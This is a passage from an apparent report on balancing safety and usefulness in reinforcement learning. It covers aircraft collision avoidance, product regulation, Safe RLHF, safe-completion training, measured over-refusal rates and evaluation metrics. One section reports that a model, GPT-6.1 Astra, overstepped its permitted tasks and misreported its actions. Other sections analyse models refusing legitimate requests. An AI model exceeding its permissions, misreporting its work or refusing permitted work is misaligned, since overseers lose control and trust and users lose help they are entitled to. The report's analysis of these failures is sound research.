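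*Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) formalizes this idea as a condition that requires, among other things, at least one control to reach its permitted maximum before the aircraft comes closest to the ground. Permissiveness here means how long the system waits before intervening, and if a gentler recovery would have been enough, it could have waited longer.

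According to *F-16 Reference*, testers flew 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres in 1998. Their two objectives were to show that the system could reduce accidents and to find any standard missions it might impede.

For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) later interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted the system. They trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued its reliability, the familiar recovery manoeuvre, and two arrows on their display that move towards each other as a takeover approaches.

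Lyons and colleagues warn that those arrows could encourage misuse, because pilots could use them to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Their evidence is limited to comments from a small group of test pilots. It doesn't measure how often pilots in ordinary squadrons use their ability to switch the system off.

### What the F-16's record shows

Shapiro reports that the final development tests included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 550 would fail. He also describes a student pilot who fainted in a turn of more than 8 g, and whose aircraft fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed by itself.

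The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of ground collisions. JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* gives the manufacturer's higher count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy also plans to install the technology on two of its aircraft types.

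Counting rescues requires judging what would have happened without the software, and experts can disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which uses a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counted all three as rescues by the software, while Lockheed Martin was certain of only one.

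The FAA VAIL Project goes further and states that no F-16 has crashed this way since the installation. That can be true only of aircraft with a working Auto GCAS. In December 2020, an F-16C hit a forest in Michigan at night, killing its pilot. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) attributes the crash to the pilot's failure to recover from disorientation and names a degraded GPS signal as a contributing factor. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes another F-16 crash, in South Korea, in which a partial power failure disabled Auto GCAS and the main flight instruments.

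Auto GCAS interrupts pilots less often than the old warnings did, and it can also rescue a pilot who has fainted. Nobody has compared it with an equally automatic system that intervenes earlier, so the number of rescues doesn't show how much of its success comes from avoiding nuisance interruptions. The argument for keeping those interruptions low is based on pilots' own accounts and their experience with warnings.

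Keeping nuisance low is also harder in a small private aircraft than in a fighter, because the small aircraft cannot climb as steeply and its autopilot generally pulls less than 2 g. It therefore has to begin its recovery earlier, when the pilot may still be planning to turn away. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that pilots of such aircraft often ignore or disable warning systems prone to nuisance. They address this by giving the system several escape routes, such as climbing straight ahead or while turning left or right. A system that can still turn left doesn't have to pull up as soon as the route straight ahead closes. Early results from 53 test flights suggested that this could keep nuisance low even with gentle manoeuvres.

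LeClair and colleagues want regulators to check, before approving such a system, that it has a minimal probability of unsafe behaviour and rarely interferes with normal flying.

### Rules that ask for safety and function

Several laws already combine the two demands, though in very different ways. None is specific to RL, so they apply based on what a machine does, regardless of how its makers trained it.

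| Rule | What is measured | Who must show it | Does a system that merely stops pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US approval of high-risk medical devices | health benefits against risks, and clinical results | the manufacturer, before sale | no |
| US rule on automatic emergency braking | collisions in tests, and needless braking in two further tests | the carmaker, who certifies its own cars | no, if it brakes needlessly in those two tests |
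| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | remaining risk, accuracy and robustness for the stated purpose | the provider, sometimes with an outside body | probably not, but the provider sets most of the targets |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping | avoidable collisions, handover to the driver and emergency stops | the carmaker, to an approval authority | yes, as a fallback |
| California traffic law | whether a stop blocks traffic and was necessary | the police report a violation to the manufacturer | not in a traffic lane, unless the stop was necessary |

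**Medical devices.** Before a manufacturer can sell a high-risk device in the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must find a "reasonable assurance" that it is safe and effective. Under federal regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks, and effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of the patients it is meant for.

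An automated insulin pump that never delivers insulin cannot cause an overdose, but the patient's blood sugar would rise to a dangerous level. Such a pump fails the test of effectiveness and also the test of safety, because it has no benefits to outweigh its risks. These tests do not apply to every device in the same way. Many moderate-risk devices reach the market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

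*Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), a rule from the US road safety agency NHTSA, requires new cars to brake by themselves when a collision is imminent. In the tests, a car must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 kilometres per hour, and with pedestrians at lower speeds.

Two further tests check for false activation. The car drives at 80 kilometres per hour, first over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks and then between two parked cars. Neither is a reason to brake. The system fails if it slows the car by 0.25 g or more beyond any braking by the driver. Emergency braking is far harder than that, so a system that always stops as a precaution would fail.

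A system could pass both tests and still brake for shadows or bridges. When NHTSA proposed the rule, it acknowledged that the two tests set only a baseline. With narrow exceptions, the agency also forbids carmakers to fit a control whose only purpose is to switch the system off. This makes false activation more serious, because the driver can't avoid it.

The rule's future is uncertain. Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a law firm's analysis, reports that a court challenge has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule. As of March 2026, carmakers still had until September 2029 to comply.

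Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand, to check that it performs consistently for its intended purpose. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. Systems that keep learning after sale need protection against feedback loops, in which their own biased outputs distort what they learn next.

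If a delivery robot counts as high-risk under the Act, one that never moves should fail the Act's requirements because it does not perform its intended purpose. But the Act sets no minimum number of deliveries, so a provider could describe the purpose as "delivery when the corridor is empty", set a modest threshold and meet it with a robot that stands still for most of the day. Technical standards may limit how freely providers can set the purpose and threshold. The obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

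UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane by themselves, mainly on motorways. The system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car slows down, switches on its hazard lights and may stop in its lane. The regulation allows this because the car would otherwise keep moving without a driver.

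California's Vehicle Code forbids drivers to stop on a road in a way that blocks normal traffic, unless the stop is necessary for safe operation or the law requires it. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. Manufacturers must also direct their cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an emergency official's request.

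These provisions address stoppages like those in San Francisco, where Waymo's cars delayed emergency services, but the exception for necessary stops is open to interpretation. A car that cannot interpret a dark traffic light may be right to stop, even though a better car could have driven on. The law could judge the stop by what this particular car could safely do, which would excuse poor software, or by what a competent driver could do, which would require the manufacturer to build a car that can handle the situation. Under either reading, an operator can comply with the traffic rules by keeping its cars in the depot.

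### Should regulators require usefulness?

One side of the debate wants regulators to set a minimum level of safety and leave the rest to buyers. A buyer cannot judge whether a robot will injure someone once in 100,000 trips, but can see within a day that it delivers nothing and return it. Buyers also want different things. A hospital may accept a slow robot that a warehouse would reject, so a regulator cannot set one speed that suits both.

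Proving usefulness also takes money and time, and people go without the product in the meantime. The economist Sam Peltzman made this argument about medicines in 1973. In 1962, US law had begun to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. Peltzman found that far fewer new drugs reached the market afterwards, without a clear improvement in their quality. A usefulness target could even make robots more dangerous. If a regulator required 95 per cent of parcels to arrive on time, a manufacturer just below the target might reduce its safety margins to meet it.

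This position is weak because the buyer isn't the only person affected. A robotaxi that stops needlessly can delay an ambulance behind it, and the patient inside didn't choose the robotaxi. A buyer annoyed by needless stops can also switch off the robot's shield, which is easier than returning the robot. The market then delivers a useful robot without the protection that the regulator approved. A safety test with the shield on is little evidence of how safely a fleet drives with it off.

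The other side concludes from such cases that poor function is itself a harm, and that regulators must require good function to keep people safe. The insulin pump and the overloaded power grid support the first claim, since doing nothing injures people in both cases. The F-16 supports the second, subject to the reservations about its record.

Defenders of a pure safety minimum can reasonably reply that every one of these examples is a safety problem, and that a regulator can deal with it as one. A regulator can prohibit blocking an ambulance, limit needless braking, and require manufacturers to report how often customers switch the shield off, or ban the off switch altogether. None of these rules requires an official to decide how many parcels a robot should deliver.

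That answer holds against a general duty to be useful, but the ban on off switches is weaker than it looks. Staff can still carry a robot past a door, and a pilot who has fainted and a pilot who is deliberately flying low need different things from the same system. LeClair and colleagues insist on a manual disconnect because an automatic system will sometimes be wrong. Where regulators restrict the switch, as NHTSA does, they become responsible for how often the mechanism intervenes unnecessarily, because the user no longer has a remedy.

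Both sides can justify a limit on needless interventions by its effect on safety. Their main disagreement is therefore about whether a machine must also accomplish its task. The owner of a parcel robot in a private warehouse bears the cost of a missed delivery and can judge that cost better than any official. A patient cannot easily judge an insulin pump before relying on it, and the patient can die if the pump fails to do its job. A hospital robot could resemble either case, depending on whether it carries office post or blood for an operation.

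## Refusal and usefulness in language models trained with reinforcement learning

A nurse who asks a chat model what dose of a painkiller is dangerous for a child may need the answer urgently, but someone planning a poisoning could ask the same question. Refusing both of them keeps the model from helping a poisoner but makes it useless to the nurse.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers, and then with reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action, and the model is the policy.

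No formula measures how good an answer is, so developers train a second network, the reward model, on human judgments. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model $R$ gives each answer a score, and the difference between the scores predicts the choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers. If the first answer scores 2 points higher, the formula predicts that 88 per cent of people will prefer it. The chat model then learns to give answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

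Suppose developers gave a model 1 point for each harmless answer and 0 for each harmful one. A model that replied "I can't help with that" to every prompt would earn the maximum, so further training could not improve it. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) notes that a refusal can be safe and still unhelpful. Developers therefore have to reward helpfulness as well. Helpfulness is easier to train than getting a robot to deliver a parcel "eventually", because a grader can mark down a refusal as soon as the answer ends.

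Over-refusal means declining a request that the model could appropriately have answered. It corresponds to a shield that blocks a safe action.

### How far the comparison with a shield goes

Some chat models run behind a component that closely resembles a shield. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes one for cybersecurity. A small detector screens all conversations using the model's internal activity. It passes suspicious ones to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system blocks or allows the conversation based on both results.

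Anthropic can change this component without retraining the model. It offers the same model to vetted people and organisations under a second name, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards.

The comparison fails for refusals that a model learns in training, because these are part of the policy itself.

| | Shield in the corridor | Classifier on a chat model | Refusal learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
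| Location | outside the policy | outside the model | inside the model |
| Basis for "unsafe" | stopping distance | written rules and labelled examples | written rules and graders' judgments |
| Evidence that it works | proof, if the model of the corridor is correct | tests | tests |
| Can engineers replace it separately? | yes | yes | no |

In the corridor, the safety of an action depends on the robot's speed and the number of free cells, whereas the harm done by an answer about painkillers depends on who reads it and what that person does next. Even if a classifier interpreted the question correctly, it would have to either block the answer for a nurse or allow it for a poisoner, unless it had information about who was asking. Vetting users provides some of this information, but only about those who apply to be vetted.

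### Safe RLHF: a limit on harm

In ordinary RLHF, people often have to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single judgment. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University instead had annotators rank answers separately by helpfulness and harmlessness, and label each answer safe or unsafe using 14 categories of harm. The annotators agreed with each other in 69 per cent of cases on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave one overall judgment.

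The researchers trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model $C$ on the safety data. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Their goal was

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(y,x)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(y,x) \le 0 \;\text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and answer } y$$

where $\theta$ stands for the chat model's weights. A model that refuses everything stays within the limit but earns little reward, so it is not the best solution if the model can answer harmless questions well.

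RL methods cannot easily guarantee a limit on every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues replaced it with a limit on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(y,x)\big] + d \le 0$$

The number $d$ controls how strict the limit is. Suppose nine answers have a cost of −1 each and a tenth, clearly harmful answer has a cost of 5. The average is −0.4, so the model meets the limit with $d = 0$ but fails it with $d = 0.5$. Every limit on an expected cost can let some harmful answers through in this way, because harmless answers offset them in the average.

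To train the model, Dai and colleagues turned the limit into an adjustable penalty:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big[ -\mathbb{E}[R] + \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}[C] + d \big) \Big]$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty for harmful answers. It falls once the model meets the limit, so training can focus on helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this training to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model. On their own test prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent. Human judges also rated the answers more helpful, by 364 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 89 per cent of comparisons with the original model. They also tried seven fixed penalties. The smallest and largest improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the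 moderate ones did worse than the adjustable penalty.

These results are dated. The model was weak even in 2023, and the training covered only exchanges of one question and one answer. The cost model also misjudged the safety of about one answer in seven in the last two rounds, so a model could exceed the safety limit even when the measurements showed it was within it.

Later researchers tried to strengthen the limit on cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticises Safe RLHF for offering no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and proposes a guarantee that holds with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chat model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model writes its answer. A guarantee about a learned cost still depends on how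 accurately the network estimates that cost.

### Safe completions: rewarding the best permissible answer

With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI moved away from training models to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how easily this goes wrong in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. They gave o3, an earlier OpenAI model, two requests for the same technical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. Because both requests sought the same details, either the full answer was unsafe or the refusal was unnecessary.

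Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. Before RL, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response. It can answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and suggest alternatives. During RL, one grader scores safety $s$ and another scores helpfulness $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A severe violation has a safety score of 0 and therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is. A borderline violation loses part of its reward. The helpfulness grader gives credit for doing what the user asked, but also for explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative. With invented scores, the possible answers to a risky request might earn the following rewards:

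| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instructions with some details left out | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Refusal with reasons and alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

The model learns to give the overview. If even an overview were unsafe, the explained refusal would earn the most reward. A harmless answer to one prompt cannot make up for a harmful answer to another, as it could under an average limit.

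The product is still a reward rather than a prohibition, so it depends on the graders' accuracy. If the safety grader mistakenly rated three out of four sets of full instructions as safe, the instructions would earn 0.75 on average, and training would favour them over the overview.

OpenAI also had to rewrite its rules. The old policy on wrongdoing required the model to refuse prompts that sought advice or instructions. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. The model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, for example. Intent still matters only when users state clearly that they want to cause harm, in which case the model should withhold even information that the policy otherwise allows.

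### What the experiments found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their type of safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, also differed in design, data and general ability. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. An AI grader judged whether each answer was safe and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

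In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made answers safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than 1 point on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and was also more helpful.

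The large gain on malicious prompts needs careful interpretation because the scale gives a bare refusal 1 point, general safety information 2, and concrete alternatives 3. A model trained to add safety information or alternatives scores higher without giving malicious users what they asked for. The harmless and dual-use prompts matter more for over-refusal, and the gains there were small in the controlled comparison.

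People who did not know OpenAI's policy also compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. Between three and five reviewers assessed each comparison.

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than the other model in its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

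The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. The human results make it less likely that the gains merely reflect the preferences of OpenAI's graders, although OpenAI also ran this study.

Safe completions also seem to be less harmful when they fail. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers could have led to moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. These percentages don't show how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

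Other researchers prefer a clearer distinction between answering and refusing. *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the model's refusals but adjusts its internal activity so that each one comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative.

### How often current models refuse wrongly

Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports how often five recent models refused harmless requests. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages, and each is on a sensitive subject but appropriate to answer. A response counts as a wrong refusal if the model declines to engage. A second set of harmful requests covers the same areas and languages, and a response passes if it does not assist the harm.

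Anthropic ran both sets in two ways. In the first, the model received only the prompt, through the API. In the second, it also received the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Same, claude.ai | Harmless requests refused, API | Same, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
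| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | – | 0.03% | – |

Every model tested both with and without the website's instructions gave fewer harmful answers with them, but also more wrong refusals. A model that refuses more is not always safer, however. On the website, Fable 5.1 gave fewer harmful answers than Sonnet 5 and also made fewer wrong refusals.

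The small percentages can also mislead, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. For Fable 5.1, the instructions prevented about 486 harmful answers per 10,000 harmful prompts and caused 34 wrong refusals per 10,000 harmless ones. If one in 1,000 sensitive requests were harmful and the test rates held in everyday use, the instructions would cause about 70 wrong refusals for every harmful answer they prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad the harmful answer would have been.

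The line between a good partial answer and a harmful one is also uncertain. Much of Fable 5.1's lower safety score on the API came from questions about illegal drugs, where the model would decline to name a dose but then describe how to inject more safely. Anthropic graded many such answers as failures because of their procedural detail, even when they discouraged drug use. A grader who gave more weight to reducing harm to people who will inject anyway might have passed them.

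Tests of coding tasks show the trade-off more clearly. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more legitimate ones. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison but refused malicious requests least often, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

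Anthropic, the developer, measured all these figures itself, without the classifiers that run in the finished product, so users may encounter more refusals than the table shows. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless uses as a precaution. It expects fewer false positives than with Fable 5 at launch but more than with Opus 5.

Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to make it, which excludes harmless requests that the company blocks on purpose. For example, Fable 5.1 may search source code for security flaws, but its classifiers block the same search in compiled programs because attackers use that technique more often. A researcher with a legitimate reason to examine a compiled program is therefore blocked, and the block does not count as a false positive.

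Changes in such rules also make trigger rates hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5's classifiers trigger 85 per cent less often than Fable's, partly because they allow source code analysis. The drop therefore reflects a narrower rule as well as any improvement in accuracy, much as a shield's intervention rate depends on both the shield and the policy.

### Passing a request to another model

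On most interfaces, when Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request, Anthropic sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the conversation can continue. The older model is a fallback, like a robot's simpler controller. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 uses the same fallback for most cybersecurity tasks.

Rerouting flagged requests to an older model loses fewer solutions than blocking them when the flags are wrong. Suppose a classifier flags 50 harmless requests, of which the new model would have solved 45 and the older one can solve 35. Rerouting them loses 10 solutions instead of the 45 lost by blocking.

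The fallback works because the older model is less capable in the dangerous area. In its card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model as substantially behind the more powerful Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. But the same weakness limits what legitimate users get. The classifiers triggered consistently in all of Anthropic's tests of cyber capability, so Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks, and a security engineer would gain almost nothing from Fable 5.1's greater ability.

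Counting refusals would miss this loss because the engineer does receive an answer. To address it, Anthropic vets professionals and gives them broader access, through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. This helps an established laboratory more than a student or a volunteer maintainer of free software, who may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

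In September 2026, OpenAI faced the opposite problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had designed to complete complex tasks with little human help. The company had planned to release it in October but cancelled the launch after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to perform, without checking back, and did not always report its actions accurately.

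Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model showed less "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. For example, a coding assistant that cannot open a file might stop and ask for access, or it might keep trying until it finds a way around the restriction. A reward for finished tasks favours the second behaviour unless the training also penalises exceeding permissions.

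Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI and co-wrote the safe-completions paper, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. If OpenAI had combined persistence and safety into one score, a large enough gain in persistence could have made up for this failure, but a separate minimum for safety prevents that.

Outsiders cannot check how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of OpenAI's standard. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, which the original Wall Street Journal report did not identify. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself. But cancelling a planned launch the day before its annual developer conference was a sacrifice, which suggests that the company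 took the standard seriously.

The case does not prove that greater persistence always leads to overreach. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), published six days before OpenAI's announcement, claims that the new model completes longer and harder tasks than Opus 5 and is much less likely than recent models to exceed the boundaries it is given. If independent tests confirm this, developers can make models more persistent and less prone to overreach at the same time.

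## Judging a method on safety and usefulness together

A buyer who wants to set a separate minimum for safety, as OpenAI appears to have done for GPT-6.1 Astra, has to measure safety and usefulness separately. Each requires several measures, because a poor method can score well on almost any single one.

### Measures to report side by side

| Measure | Definition | How a poor method can score well |
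|---|---|---|
| Violations in training | total number from the first training step on | its developers count only the last stage of training |
| Violations in use | runs with at least one violation ÷ all runs | it stands still |
| Task success | runs that finish the task within the time limit ÷ all runs | it takes dangerous shortcuts |
| Relative return | return compared with the best safe policy or a stated baseline | its developers pick a weak baseline |
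| Intervention rate | decisions that the shield changes ÷ all decisions | the shield misses dangers |
| Wrongly blocked actions | safe proposals that the shield blocks ÷ all safe proposals | the shield lets everything through |
| Training data | steps in the real environment until the policy meets its requirements | its developers leave out failed attempts and earlier training |
| Slowest response | longest time from an observation to a checked action | the shield skips its check when time runs short |

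Violations during training should be counted in total, because every collision does harm even if the robot later learns to avoid it. Once the robot is in use, a rate per run is clearer than a rate per step. If a robot hits one person in every run of 1,000 steps, it violates its safety rule in 0.1 per cent of steps but in 100 per cent of runs.

Relative return needs a zero point as well as a best value. Let $J$ be the return of the trained policy, $J_{safe}$ that of the best safe policy, and $J_0$ that of some useless policy:

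$$\frac{J - J_0}{J_{safe} - J_0}$$

In the earlier delivery example, the trained robot earned 70 points and the best safe policy earned 80. If the useless policy earns 0 points because it never starts a trip, the robot scores 87.5 per cent. If the useless policy instead waits in the corridor for 100 steps and earns −100, the robot scores 94 per cent. If nobody knows the best safe return, engineers can compare the robot with the controller already in use, but they have to state how well that controller was tuned.

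The share of safe actions that a shield blocks is easy to confuse with the share of its interventions that are wrong. Suppose a policy makes 10,000 proposals, of which 9,900 are safe. The shield blocks 198 of the safe ones and 95 of the 100 unsafe ones. It has wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the safe proposals, but 68 per cent of its interventions were wrong. The manufacturer will prefer to quote the lower figure, although staff will notice how often the interventions are wrong. The shield also let through 5 unsafe actions, which neither percentage measures.

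The amount of training data matters most when every trial carries a risk. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* gives the example of health apps that learn when to send a message. A user who gets too many badly timed messages may delete the app, which ends the learning for that person. Simulator steps carry far less risk, so developers should report them separately from real-world trials.

A response-time percentile can look strict and still allow many late decisions. A robot with a 50-millisecond cycle makes 72,000 decisions an hour, so if 99.9 per cent arrive on time, 72 an hour are late.

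### What zero violations prove

A clean test record limits how dangerous a robot can plausibly be. If it causes a violation with probability $p$ per run, the probability that $n$ independent runs contain none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs without a violation | 95% upper bound per run | Violations this could mean at 100 trips a day |
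|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | nine or ten a day |
| 300 | 1.0% | one a day |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | one every ten days |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | one every hundred days |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. The bound only means that a robot with a higher rate would pass such a test less than 5 per cent of the time.

It also holds only for conditions like those in the test. Three thousand trips down one corridor on a quiet night provide little evidence about trips on a busy Monday morning. If the runs share a hidden condition, such as a dry floor, they are not independent evidence about wet floors.

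Evaluating a training method requires many trained policies as well as many test runs. Suppose engineers train five robots and test each 600 times without a violation. They have 3,000 clean test runs, but a sixth robot trained the same way may still be unsafe. With five good policies out of five, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the share of training runs that produce a bad policy is 45 per cent.

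The bound fails if the engineers repeat the test until the robot passes. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of completing a series of 3,000 runs without a violation. If the engineers test 20 equally dangerous versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. They therefore have to fix the number of runs beforehand and report every series.

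If a shield has a safety proof, tests mainly check its model, because the proof covers every run within the model, including rare ones that no test would reach.

### Choosing between four robots

In this invented comparison, engineers test four methods in simulation, with 3,000 runs each. For a method to pass, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its probability of a violation in a run must be at most 0.1 per cent. It must also succeed in at least 80 per cent of runs and always respond within 50 milliseconds, the length of the real robot's cycle.

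| Method | Violations | Upper bound | Success | Slowest response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.10% | 55% | 10 ms | fails on success |
| B | 0 | 0.10% | 92% | 20 ms | passes |
| C | 12 | 0.65% | 97% | 5 ms | fails on violations |
| D | 0 | 0.10% | 95% | 70 ms | fails on response time |

Only B meets all three requirements. If several methods had met them, the engineers could have ranked those methods by success rate. B would still have ranked above A if the minimum success rate had been 50 per cent.

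Method D looks better than B in simulation, where the simulator can pause for the 70 milliseconds D's shield takes to respond. A moving robot can't wait that long, so D's clean record in simulation doesn't carry over to the robot. A faster computer might solve the problem. The engineers could also double the cycle to 100 milliseconds, but they would then have to repeat the test because the robot would travel twice as far between decisions.

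A weighted sum would treat the same data differently. If the score is the success rate minus the violation rate, both in per cent, C scores 96.6, D 95, B 92 and A 55, so C ranks first despite its 12 violations.

The engineers can adjust the weights until B scores highest. If each percentage point of violations subtracts 20 points and each millisecond subtracts 0.1, B scores 90, C 88.5 and D 88. But if C's developers then raise its success rate to 99 per cent without preventing any violations, C scores 90.5 and overtakes B. A linear penalty for time has a similar flaw, since it penalises an increase from 49 to 51 milliseconds as much as one from 9 to 11, although only the first makes the robot miss its deadline.

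Luck can decide whether a robot meets a minimum requirement. A robot with a true violation rate of 0.03 per cent is well within a limit of 0.1 per cent, but has only a 41 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. A longer test is fairer. With about 10,500 runs, the engineers can accept up to five violations and still support the same limit, and this robot would pass 90 per cent of the time.

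If C's 12 violations were only scratched door frames, a limit of 1 per cent might be reasonable, and C would then be the best choice.

### An early comparison of three kinds of shield

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, made what they describe as the first experimental comparison of three ways to correct an action: masking, which is a pre-shield, and replacement and projection, which are post-shields. Projection always picks the safe action closest to the one proposed, while replacement may pick any safe action.

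They tested all three on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and must hold its position against random disturbances. All shields used the same safe set, so differences in the results came from the type of correction. They trained five algorithms with ten random seeds each, for 200,000 steps on the quadrotor.

The table shows results from 30 test episodes on the quadrotor, for policies trained without an extra penalty for unsafe proposals. The first number is the reward, where values closer to zero are better, and the second is the intervention rate. TD3 and the first version of PPO choose from a continuous range of actions, while the second version of PPO chooses from a fixed list.

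| Shield | TD3 | PPO, continuous | PPO, fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.90 | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Replacement, random safe action | −0.19 / 12% | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% |
| Replacement, safe controller | −0.26 / 5% | −0.27 / 27% | −0.34 / 41% |
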